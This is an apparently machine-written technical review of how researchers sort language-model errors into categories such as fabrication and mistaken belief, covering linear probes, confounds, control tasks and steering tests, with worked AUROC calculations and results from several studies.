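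The proof also requires that both measures move in the same direction as the underlying process. Error categories can easily violate this condition, because a sample counted in one category can't be counted in another. Lowering the temperature turns some fabrications into mistaken beliefs, so changing one setting moves the two rates in opposite directions. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* discusses a pattern that John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed for such cases. In this pattern, called a reversed association, the two measures move together under some conditions and in opposite directions under others. Kadlec and van Rooij agree that this pattern is enough to infer at least two processes.

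A patient's brain may also reorganize after an injury, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Paulesu and colleagues scanned JB while she judged whether letters rhymed, and found activity in Broca's area, which other people also use for this task. This suggests her remaining abilities did not depend on a reorganized brain. Suppressing a feature in a model leaves its weights unchanged, so slow reorganization is not a concern, although later layers may partly compensate during the same run.

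Even when a double dissociation is sound, researchers can disagree about what the components are. One common explanation of JB's deficit is damage to a "phonological store" that briefly holds the sounds of words. Bradley Buchsbaum and Mark D'Esposito have challenged this concept, proposing that the damage affected a system linking speech perception to speech production, which would impair short-term memory even if there were no separate store. Paulesu and colleagues defend some modularity because JB's Broca's area could work without input from the damaged region.

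The same dispute applies to AI models. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that layers and attention heads do not map cleanly onto constructs such as working memory, and that two systems can produce similar outputs through different computations. Fabrication could regularly result from failed retrieval without having its own component. Anyone claiming a match should therefore specify whether a match requires dedicated components or only a distinctive use of shared ones.

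### Why decoding alone proves little

Researchers often begin by training a probe to predict the category from hidden states. The model computes the probabilities of its answers from those states, and the sampling software adds only random numbers. Taken together, the hidden states must therefore contain whatever determines whether the answers to a question vary or repeat, so a probe's success doesn't by itself show that it has found an internal state of fabrication.

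Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, make this argument more precise. They distinguish four points at which a researcher can observe a model's computation:

component updates → hidden state → token probabilities → meanings

The component updates are the vectors that attention heads and feed-forward networks add to the hidden state. A feed-forward network is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Each step from the component updates to the grouped answers is a fixed calculation that discards information. Adding up the updates hides which component contributed what, just as a total of 7 could come from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2. Converting the hidden state to token probabilities discards the hidden state's length. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" become the same answer.

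Earlier points in the model's computation contain enough information to calculate anything that a researcher can calculate from the meanings. The hidden states must therefore contain enough information to calculate the spread of the model's answers. But if two errors have identical distributions over meanings and different internal causes, no method that looks only at the meanings can tell them apart, however many samples it uses.

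The guarantee covers the hidden states as a whole. The vector at a single token may not contain everything, because later words of the answer also depend on other tokens. The argument also doesn't show that the hidden states contain a state of fabrication. With the weights fixed, the text of the question determines the probabilities of all the answers too, and nobody would say that the text contains such a state.

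The argument does not show whether a simple probe can read the label. Liang and colleagues distinguish information available at some point in the computation from information a given method can use. They tested this distinction by training probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The first probe used features of the meanings of sampled answers, and each later one added features from an earlier point in the computation. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA and on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

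| Features available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 |

On PopQA, adding component updates made the probe slightly worse. Extra features cannot remove information, so the probe made poorer use of the information it had. The gains from using the model's internals were small overall, but on the open-ended questions hidden states helped most with confident errors. These results concern correctness, which depends on facts about the world as well as on the model. The architecture does not guarantee that hidden states will distinguish true answers from false ones, so decoding correctness is more informative than decoding the spread of the answers.

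The layer at which a probe can first read the label also matters. If the probe can read it only from the last layer, it may just be detecting the flat probabilities the model is about to produce. Reading it at an earlier layer, before the model's provisional predictions become similarly flat, would be better evidence that the probe has found a cause of those probabilities.

Finally, a label that can be read from a model's hidden states may play little part in its behavior. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models move through a text maze in which a wind carried them onto a reward or a punishment. They found a direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-4B that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Adding a vector along it changed 3.8% of the model's actions, compared with at most 1% for each of eight control directions. But removing the direction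 only reduced their measure of how differently the model responded to announcements of good and bad outcomes from 0.313 to 0.303, so the model's normal response hardly depended on it at the layer they tested.

### Five levels of evidence

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides evidence about a model's abilities into behavioral, representational and mechanistic levels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. For error categories, it helps to divide the evidence into five levels, from weakest to strongest, each with a result that would refute it.

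1. The label is decodable. A probe predicts it for new questions from the same dataset. This claim fails if the probe does no better than guessing at any layer or token, though such a failure shows only that this type of probe cannot read the label. A success means little unless the probe also does better than a classifier that sees only the question's text.

2. The categories are separable from one another, and not just from correct answers, after researchers match the questions for difficulty, subject, answer length and number of possible answers. The claim fails if matching removes the difference. Researchers cannot match fabrications and mistaken beliefs for entropy, because the definitions of the categories make it differ, but they can check how the probe's score changes with it. A steady rise from mistaken belief through confusion to fabrication would suggest a continuum rather than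 three states.

3. The separation transfers to other subjects, other wordings and labels from a different procedure. It fails if performance on the new data falls to chance. Partial transfer can show what the probe was really reading. In the maze experiments, a direction fitted on numerical reports of the outcome kept at least 87% of its above-chance performance on verbal reports. A direction fitted on outcomes that the model had known in advance kept only 24–55% on unannounced ones, even with the same numerical report afterwards. It therefore depended on how the model had learned of the outcome as well as on whether the outcome was good.

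4. Interventions are selective. One changes fabrications and spares mistaken beliefs, and another does the reverse. This fails if every effective intervention changes both to a similar degree, or if random vectors of the same length work equally well. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that a manipulation can change behavior as intended without producing the intended state. Steering a model toward "I don't know", for example, might only make those words more likely.

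5. An account of the computation predicts new cases. It describes which parts of the model do what, and it predicts before sampling which questions will produce which errors. The most useful predictions are about cases where behavior and mechanism should come apart, such as a question about continents on which a model fabricates but can give only a few different answers. The account fails if these predictions do. Even if they succeed, they support it only for similar models and tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against generalizing such interpretations beyond their evidence.

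Researchers need not establish these levels in order. They may find an effective steering vector before they find a good probe, since Sadeghi and Becker showed that the best directions for steering and probing differ. But decoding, separation and transfer are all correlational, and a model could pass all three tests without using the information that the probe decodes. To claim that the mechanisms are distinct, researchers therefore need at least selective interventions.

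### When behavioral categories are enough

A developer may not need to identify a mechanism. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, as long as a test with blocks predicts something he does care about. Error categories could be useful in the same way if they predict which remedy will work, as Kim and colleagues found for theirs. Messick goes further in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* and defines validity to include the use of scores as a basis for action. In AI research, supporters of "pragmatic interpretability" similarly judge their methods by measurable results rather than by whether they explain the model.

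This position is reasonable, but it also needs a test. The categories help a developer choose a remedy only if the best remedy, after accounting for cost, differs between them. Suppose that looking up documents corrects 60% of fabrications and 40% of mistaken beliefs, while resampling, at the same cost, corrects 20% and 10%. Looking up documents works better on fabrications than on mistaken beliefs, but the developer should use it for both, so knowing the category would not change the decision. The categories should also do better than a simple rule based on entropy, or the developer could use entropy alone.

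Purely predictive categories are least reliable in new situations. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counselor often has to predict behavior when nobody has measured how well a test works in those circumstances, and must then rely on what psychologists know about the underlying construct. Similarly, when a developer retrains a model or tries a new remedy, the old success rates may no longer apply, and without some idea of the mechanism, the developer has to measure them again.

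## Predicting the category from hidden states

Training a probe to detect error categories inside a model requires only labeled questions and one recorded vector for each. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict their five error types in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The probes did well on the type closest to fabrication and much worse on those closest to mistaken belief and confusion.

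### Building the probe

The model first answers each question once by greedy decoding while the researcher records its hidden states. It then answers the same question 30 more times by sampling, and the researcher labels the question from those samples. The probe has to predict this label from the hidden states of the first answer, whose text shows little of the behavior the label describes.

The probe itself is a logistic regression, which converts a hidden state *h* into a probability:

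P(type | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵀh + b))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that questions of the chosen type get high probabilities. A penalty on large weights makes it harder for the probe to memorize the training questions, which is a risk when *h* contains several thousand numbers.

The researcher also has to choose which token's hidden state to use. Orgad and colleagues tried to tell right answers from wrong ones at every token. The signal was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model began to write, and peaked on the tokens of the answer itself. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 on the answer.

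For error categories, probing at the answer tokens is riskier than probing at the end of the question, before the model has written a name, because the probe can use the answer's identity. Mistral's repeated wrong answers included "Betty Grable" and "Robinson Crusoe", while its scattered answers about *The Kill List* included "Barry Lincoff" and "Jeremy Holiday". A probe could partly separate the two types by detecting famous names.

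Finally, the researcher chooses a layer. If she compared 32 layers at four tokens on her test questions, she would be picking the best of 128 scores, and part of that score's lead over the others would be luck. Orgad and colleagues avoided this by setting aside a fifth of the training questions to choose the layer. For most datasets, they had 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing.

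### Results for the five types

Each type has its own probe, which treats questions of that type as positives and all other questions as negatives. The negatives include other errors, refusals, and questions the model usually gets right. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Error type | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
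| Consistently correct | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Consistently incorrect | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Two competing | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Many answers | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that hidden states carry fine-grained information about errors. Even the low scores are well above chance, as they note, but an AUROC of 0.59 means the probe ranks a question the model consistently gets wrong above a question from another category only 59% of the time.

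On Winobias, where the model chooses between two professions, the probes for consistently incorrect answers reached 0.79–0.90. These higher scores may not reflect a distinct state of mistaken belief, because the comparison was different. Winobias produced no refusals and no questions with many answers, so most of the negatives were probably questions the model usually got right. The probes for consistently correct answers scored almost the same, 0.83–0.89. Both sets of probes may simply have been separating right answers from wrong ones.

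On a set of arithmetic problems, fabrication was also no longer the easier type to detect. The probes for many answers scored 0.69–0.90, and those for consistently incorrect answers scored 0.69–0.91.

### Why the scores do not establish three states

Since AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative, a score against the rest is an average over the classes that make up the rest:

AUROC(A against the rest) = Σ share(k) · AUROC(A against k)

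Here share(k) is the fraction of the negatives that belong to class *k*.

Suppose that a dataset contains equal numbers of fabrications, confusions and mistaken beliefs. A probe gives every fabrication a lower score than every other error, but its scores for confusions and mistaken beliefs are indistinguishable. When we use this score to detect mistaken beliefs, half of the negatives are fabrications, which it always ranks correctly, and half are confusions, where it can only guess:

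½ × 1.0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75

The calculation for confusion is the same. A single signal that separates fabrication from everything else therefore gives AUROCs of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.75, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of three states. On TriviaQA, the published scores for the "consistently incorrect" and "two competing answers" categories are all below 0.75.

We can get closer to the published pattern by including questions that the model answers correctly. In an invented set of 100 questions, 60 are consistently correct, 10 consistently incorrect, 10 two competing and 20 many answers. A measure of how widely the answers spread would rank the last two types perfectly, but it would not distinguish a repeated right answer from a repeated wrong one. Used to separate each type from the rest (and reversed where necessary), this measure would score 1.0 for many answers, 0.88 for consistently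 correct, 0.78 for two competing and 0.67 for consistently incorrect. The real probes may have worked differently, but a single scale of answer spread is enough to produce high scores for many answers and consistently correct ones, and a low score for consistently incorrect ones.

Low scores don't prove that the states are the same, either. If the three types of error in the first example lay on one scale, with mistaken beliefs at one end, confusions in the middle, fabrications at the other end and no overlap, that scale would separate any two types perfectly. But its AUROC for confusion against the rest would be 0.5, because confusions would score higher than all of one type and none of the other.

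Testing the categories in pairs would solve this problem. A researcher would train or score one probe on only fabrications and mistaken beliefs, another on only mistaken beliefs and confusions, and a third on only confusions and fabrications. She would exclude correct answers, refusals and errors that fit two types, and match the questions in each pair of classes on properties such as difficulty. In the first example, the pairwise AUROCs would be 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0, showing that the probe can't separate mistaken beliefs from confusions. Orgad and colleagues don't report pairwise scores.

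The categories could still lie on a continuum even if scores were high in all three tests. She could check for this by training a probe on only fabrications and mistaken beliefs, then seeing whether most confusions score between the two.

### Transfer to other datasets

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their probes for telling right answers from wrong ones work on new kinds of questions. They did not test this for the error types. Their ten datasets covered trivia, film roles, common-sense reasoning, arithmetic, the sentiment of movie reviews, and questions with a supporting text. They trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, using the token and layer that worked best on the test dataset. This choice favors transfer, because someone with a new dataset would not know which token and layer work best.

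Most scores were above 0.5, but this was less encouraging than it first looked. Each score was the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so that a probe whose signal had reversed would also count. As a result, even a useless probe could not score below 0.5.

Orgad and colleagues then compared the transferred probes with a baseline that needs no training, the lowest raw score that the model assigned to any token of its answer. The probes rarely beat this baseline, though some did when the tasks needed similar skills, such as trivia and film roles, or different tests of common sense. They infer from this that models have several "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness.

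Poor transfer is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it may seem. A probe can score well on one dataset by identifying subjects that the model handles badly, such as opera or tennis, but this will not help with arithmetic. Probes trained on different datasets can therefore use different directions even if the model produces errors in the same way on both.

Output probabilities are also a strong baseline within a single dataset. On TriviaQA, the lowest token probability in the answer detected errors about as well as the probe did for both base models. Its AUROC was 0.85 compared with the probe's 0.84 on Mistral-7B, and both methods scored 0.82 on Llama-3-8B. The probe was clearly better only for the instruction-trained models.

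Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, found similar variation between models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Using probes on hidden states instead of the probability of the chosen answer raised the AUROC only from 0.809 to 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B, but from 0.65 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A probe therefore adds less when the model's probabilities are already informative. The results for the five error types include no such baseline, so we do not know whether the probes predict the types better than the greedy answer's probabilities would.

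### Choosing among 30 answers

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the correctness probe to choose one of the 30 sampled answers to each question. If a model usually gives a wrong answer but the probe selects the right one, the model's hidden states contain information that its usual answer does not reflect. The table shows the share of correct choices for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA.

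| Sampled answers | Random choice | Most common answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct, with some errors | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, correct at least once | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Two competing | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| Many answers, correct at least once | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Many answers, never correct | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 64% | 67% | 71% |

The paper's main text lists a gain for the subtype with many answers, none of them correct. This must be a mistake, because no method can choose a correct answer from a set that contains none. The paper's tables give 0% for that subtype and show the gain in the subtype where the correct answer appears at least once.

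For the question about the Welsh town, the probe chose one "Blaenavon" over 29 copies of "Caerleon". For a question about a performer famous for her extravagant hats, it chose "Carmen Miranda" over 27 copies of "Betty Grable". The model's errors on these questions are mistaken beliefs by our definition, but its hidden states differed between the wrong and right answers.

The 53% for such questions should be compared with a stricter baseline than picking a sample at random. If 29 of 30 samples give the same wrong answer and one gives the correct answer, a random sample is correct once in 30 tries, but a random choice between the two distinct answers is correct half of the time. A meaningless score that depended only on an answer's wording could therefore pick the correct answer on many of these questions. On Winobias, which offers two professions, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct chose correctly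 on 54% of the mostly incorrect questions, close to the 50% expected by chance. The probes for the other three models did better than chance, at 65–70%. The 78% for two competing answers on TriviaQA is also hard to explain by chance.

The overall gain was inconsistent. For the base version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the probe chose the correct answer on 62% of questions, while picking the most common answer was correct on 65%. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors. It shows that a probe can use hidden states to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one after the model has written each of them. This might be possible even when the model could not retrieve the answer beforehand, much as a person may recognize a name that they could not recall.

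### Predicting the spread of answers

Probes can also predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning, without sorting the errors into types. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers per question, calculated their semantic entropy, and split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups at the threshold that minimized variation within the groups. They then trained a logistic regression to predict a question's group from the hidden states of one greedy answer.

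Across several models and four question sets, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.7–0.95. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. Scores rose toward the later layers for short answers, but more often peaked in intermediate layers for full sentences. This may be because the last layers mainly serve to predict the next word, which may have little to do with the answer's overall meaning.

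To test whether the probe tracked the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage from which it could work out the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it was trained without passages. The probe therefore doesn't rely on the question alone, but it could still be detecting whether the prompt contains a relevant passage, because the experiment didn't separate the passage's presence from the fall in entropy.

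These probes also detected errors better than correctness probes did on datasets they weren't trained on, by about 2 to 11 AUROC points depending on the model and answer length. Within the training dataset, the two kinds did about equally well. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. A correctness probe may instead learn which subjects the model tends to get wrong, which would not help on other datasets.

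Like semantic entropy, these probes cannot distinguish mistaken beliefs from reliable knowledge. Dividing the scores into high and low also creates two classes where there may be no natural boundary.

### Confidence that follows consistency

More recent work suggests that a model can end up tracking consistency even when researchers train it to predict accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, worked with ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict its accuracy, meaning the probability that it would assign to the correct option. They compared these predictions with the model's output consistency:

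consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy over the options and M is the number of options. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 97%. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if another one is. A mistaken belief has high consistency and low accuracy.

Yax and colleagues trained a linear probe together with small additions to the model's weights. Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on test questions was 0.73. Because training could have changed the models' computation, this result doesn't show what the original hidden states contained.

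That average combines different results for medicine and arithmetic. In medicine, the test questions came from specialties left out of the training set, such as ophthalmology. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. This confidence was high both for questions the model reliably got right and for many it reliably got wrong. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

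When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions, but the same models' confidence tracked consistency on science or medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence shifted from tracking accuracy toward tracking consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data. Yax and colleagues chose their topic splits to keep accuracy similar in training and test, so a large difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the shift.

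The final hidden state determines the probabilities of the options, so a probe there could compute consistency almost directly. To check this, Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network. Predictions became less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.55, but still followed consistency on science and medicine. On arithmetic, the advantage for accuracy nearly disappeared. Consistency can therefore be predicted from hidden states well before the output, at least after this kind of training.

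*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) offers similar evidence. Training confidence on whether answers were correct worked better than other methods, but the advantage did not hold when the subject changed.

These results make it doubtful that a probe trained on one subject would detect mistaken beliefs in another. Yax and colleagues argue that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with the same internal signal for both. That would explain their findings, but it is also possible that a distinct signal exists and the training failed to find it. Their models also made predictions before answering, while the probe that scored "Blaenavon" higher used hidden states from the finished answers.

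### What else a probe could be using

A probe may predict a category by detecting another property of the question that tends to accompany that category. Kossen and colleagues noticed this when their probes for Llama-2-7B scored very highly on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even in the early layers. Unlike their other datasets, BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy. The probe needed only to detect that a question was yes-or-no. Similarly, a fabrication probe could merely detect that a question asks for a name rather than a continent.

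The subject's fame could have a similar effect. Suppose 80% of fabrications and 20% of mistaken beliefs are about obscure people. A probe that detects only whether the person is obscure would rank a fabrication above a mistaken belief in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and tie in another 32%. Each tie counts as half a success, so the AUROC would be 0.80. Among obscure people alone, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.5.

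Question difficulty and answer length also need to be checked as possible confounds. Models are more likely to fabricate answers to questions that few models can answer, so a probe might detect that a question is hard but nothing about how the error arose. Sampled answers can diverge in more places when they are full names or long titles than when they are single words, so a probe on the last answer token might predict the spread from the length.

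Differences in prompt format can even give a probe a perfect score. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen3-14B has separate internal states for three kinds of reasoning. They took 250 questions of each kind from a different benchmark, using LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

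A probe for the source of each question was bound to reach 100% too, because each benchmark supplied exactly one kind of reasoning. The benchmarks also differed in vocabulary, style and number of options. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove the source, number of options and response length from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance for three classes, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

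This conclusion goes too far. Since source and reasoning label were identical, removing the source also removed the average difference between the three kinds of reasoning. A logistic regression can't learn to separate classes with equal averages, so accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model had three reasoning states. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may have removed real signal, and suggest removing only the other two properties. Their results are consistent with a probe that uses format alone, and they show that perfect accuracy in such a design is not evidence about reasoning.

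The steering results also did not support separate reasoning states. Adding the difference between two class averages corrected 40% of the wrong answers tested, compared with 32% for random directions of the same length. The test used at most 15 questions, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The same problem would arise if a researcher took fabrications from a set of obscure biographies and mistaken beliefs from a set of common misconceptions. Orgad and colleagues largely avoided it by labeling all the types within one dataset, TriviaQA, but that dataset still mixes questions about names, places, numbers and titles.

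### Control tasks and matched sets

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorize. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be labeled 7. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing the label for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

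A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but the network could memorize the control task's arbitrary labels much more easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether a probe relied on memorization.

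The method assumes that the hidden states contain nothing that helps predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after one of its probes scored 74% on a control task, although other tests had suggested that this probe could learn little by itself. The random label assigned to each word depends on the word's identity, which hidden states do contain.

For error categories, the control task has to be adapted by assigning the random labels to something that recurs, preferably the suspected confound. Each trivia question usually appears only once, so a probe trained on random labels for individual questions would learn nothing that carries over to the test set. Every probe would score about 0.5 on the control task, and its selectivity would look excellent.

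*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes controls that could be adapted here. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control task assigns a single random label to all states at each position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between state and label. The real probes outperformed this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they must have used more than position.

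In the earlier example, we could also shuffle the labels "fabrication" and "mistaken belief" separately among obscure and well-known people. A control probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.80 by detecting obscurity, so a real probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would have a selectivity of only 0.05.

A researcher can deal with the confound before training by pairing each fabrication with a mistaken belief about an equally well-known subject. The two answers should have the same type and length, and the two questions should be about equally difficult for other models. Orgad and colleagues built a dataset that would make this matching easier. All its questions take the form "Who acted as [figure name] in the movie [movie name]?", so the format is constant and every answer is an actor's name. They used it to test error detection and transfer, but a researcher comparing error categories within it would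 still have to match the films and actors for fame.

A second model can serve as a further control. Suppose a probe on Llama's hidden states predicts which questions Mistral will fabricate answers to as accurately as a probe on Mistral's own hidden states. The probes would then be using something about the questions, because Llama's hidden states contain no record of what happened inside Mistral. This test works best on questions where the two models make different kinds of error, as LLaDA and Dream often did in the comparison by Darshan and colleagues.

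## Steering to test whether the model had the knowledge

A model can answer a question wrongly because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but failed to use it. The sampled answers can look the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell the cases apart.

Direct questions about the relevant facts can provide some evidence of whether a model had the knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between two candidate answers. Separate questions checked whether they knew the fact that supports the right candidate and the fact that rules out the wrong one. One version of Claude knew both facts for 76% of the items, yet chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. Knowing both facts did help, since these figures imply that it chose wrongly on about 40% of the other items.

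### Labeling knowledge separately for each model

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, developed a way to sort a model's errors by whether it had the knowledge. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended it. Both papers used Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The labeling has three steps:

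1. The model answers each question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at temperature 0.5.
2. If all six answers are correct, the researchers count the model as having the knowledge. If none is, they count it as lacking the knowledge. They drop the questions in between.
3. The model answers the questions it knows again, with different text before each question. A wrong answer at this point is an error despite knowledge.

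On TriviaQA, the models got about two-thirds of the questions right every time and about 30% wrong every time. On Natural Questions, the figures were about 31% and 62%. Only 3–5% of questions fell in between. When the researchers varied the temperature, the number of samples and other settings, the labels agreed 92–94% of the time on average. Agreement fell to about 80% when they removed the solved examples from the prompt.

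Some of the texts added in the third step were instructions to be accurate, and others requests for help in the style of different characters. One described a student called Bob who needed only half marks to pass a test. With these texts, the models gave wrong answers to 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions they had the knowledge to answer, and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions. In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues also put false answers in the prompt, such as Berlin for the capital of France, which raised the range to 11–24%.

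Even an instruction to tell the truth could cause an error. Llama normally gave the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". When two models both knew the answers, only 9–16% of their errors were on the same questions, so researchers can't reuse one model's labels for another.

### Four kinds of error

Simhi and colleagues sort errors into four kinds by whether the model had the knowledge and whether it was certain. They measure certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable first tokens, or by semantic entropy. The table adds the closest working category for each kind of error.

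| Name in HACK | Knowledge | Certainty | Closest working category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty misalignment | present | high | mistaken belief |
| Hesitation | present | low | confusion or fabrication |
| Uninformed guess | absent | high | mistaken belief |
| Informed hedging | absent | low | confusion or fabrication |

Mistaken belief falls into two of the four cells. If Llama repeats "Arctic fox" in every sample after the instruction about truthfulness, its error is a certainty misalignment, whereas a model that repeats the same answer because it never learned Greenland's national animal is making an uninformed guess. The grid doesn't separate confusion from fabrication, because both have low certainty. The word "hedging" is also slightly misleading, since a model can give a low-certainty answer without expressing doubt.

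The working categories describe how answers vary under one prompt, whereas errors despite knowledge involve two prompts. The model answers these questions correctly every time under the original prompt, so the same question can count as reliable knowledge under that prompt and as a mistaken belief under another.

The label also depends on how hard the researcher looks for the knowledge. In the earlier Welsh town example, one of Mistral's 30 answers was correct. If we treat each answer as a single draw, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of "Blaenavon" from about 3% to 0.1%. Six attempts at 0.5 would almost certainly miss it, and the error would count as missing knowledge, even though a probe could pick the right answer out of the 30.

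### The steering test

In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues checked their labels by adding another instruction to be factual. This corrected 9–51% of the errors the model made despite having the knowledge, but only 1–3% of the other errors. For most prompts, a probe distinguished correct answers and the two kinds of error with only about 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%.

For HACK, Simhi and colleagues used steering instead. Steering adds no documents or facts, so they reasoned that it could correct an error only if the model already had the knowledge. They carried out the test as follows:

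1. They took up to 1,000 errors of each kind and 1,000 correct answers, and used 70% of each set for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. They recorded the outputs of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer, at the last token of the answer.
3. They chose the 48 heads whose outputs best distinguished wrong answers from correct ones.
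4. For each head, they averaged the outputs over correct answers (F) and over wrong answers (H), and added a multiple of the difference to the head's output E while the model answered the test questions:

   E′ = E + α(F − H), with α = 5

5. They counted how many wrong answers became correct, and how many correct answers became wrong.

They ran the test separately for each kind of error, so errors made despite knowledge and errors from missing knowledge had different steering vectors. The table shows the share of errors that steering corrected. Each range covers four types of added text.

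| Model | TriviaQA, knowledge absent | TriviaQA, knowledge present | Natural Questions, knowledge absent | Natural Questions, knowledge present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5–7% | 18–21% | 4–7% | 7–13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5–7% | 13–17% | 2–5% | 11–19% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 6–7% | 14–19% | 4–6% | 13–23% |

The paper summarizes this as a reduction of up to 22% where the model had the knowledge and less than 8% where it did not. Steering worked better on errors the model made despite having the knowledge in every comparison, though the gap was sometimes small. For Gemma on Natural Questions with the story about Bob, the reduction was 7.3% where the model had the knowledge and 4.9% where it did not.

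Steering also turned up to 7% of correct answers into wrong ones. These new errors can outnumber the corrections because correct answers are much more common than errors despite knowledge. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Llama knows, asked with the more realistic prompts, the model would get about 52 wrong. Steering would correct eight of those but make about 29 correct answers wrong. This form of steering may be useful as a test, but it would be a poor way to correct errors.

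### Confident errors despite knowledge

Simhi and colleagues found that 9–43% of errors despite knowledge were confident, depending on the model, dataset and certainty measure. They set the threshold for "confident" to best separate wrong answers from correct ones, which tends to keep this share low. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make its errors more confident. By the probability measure, about a fifth of errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained one.

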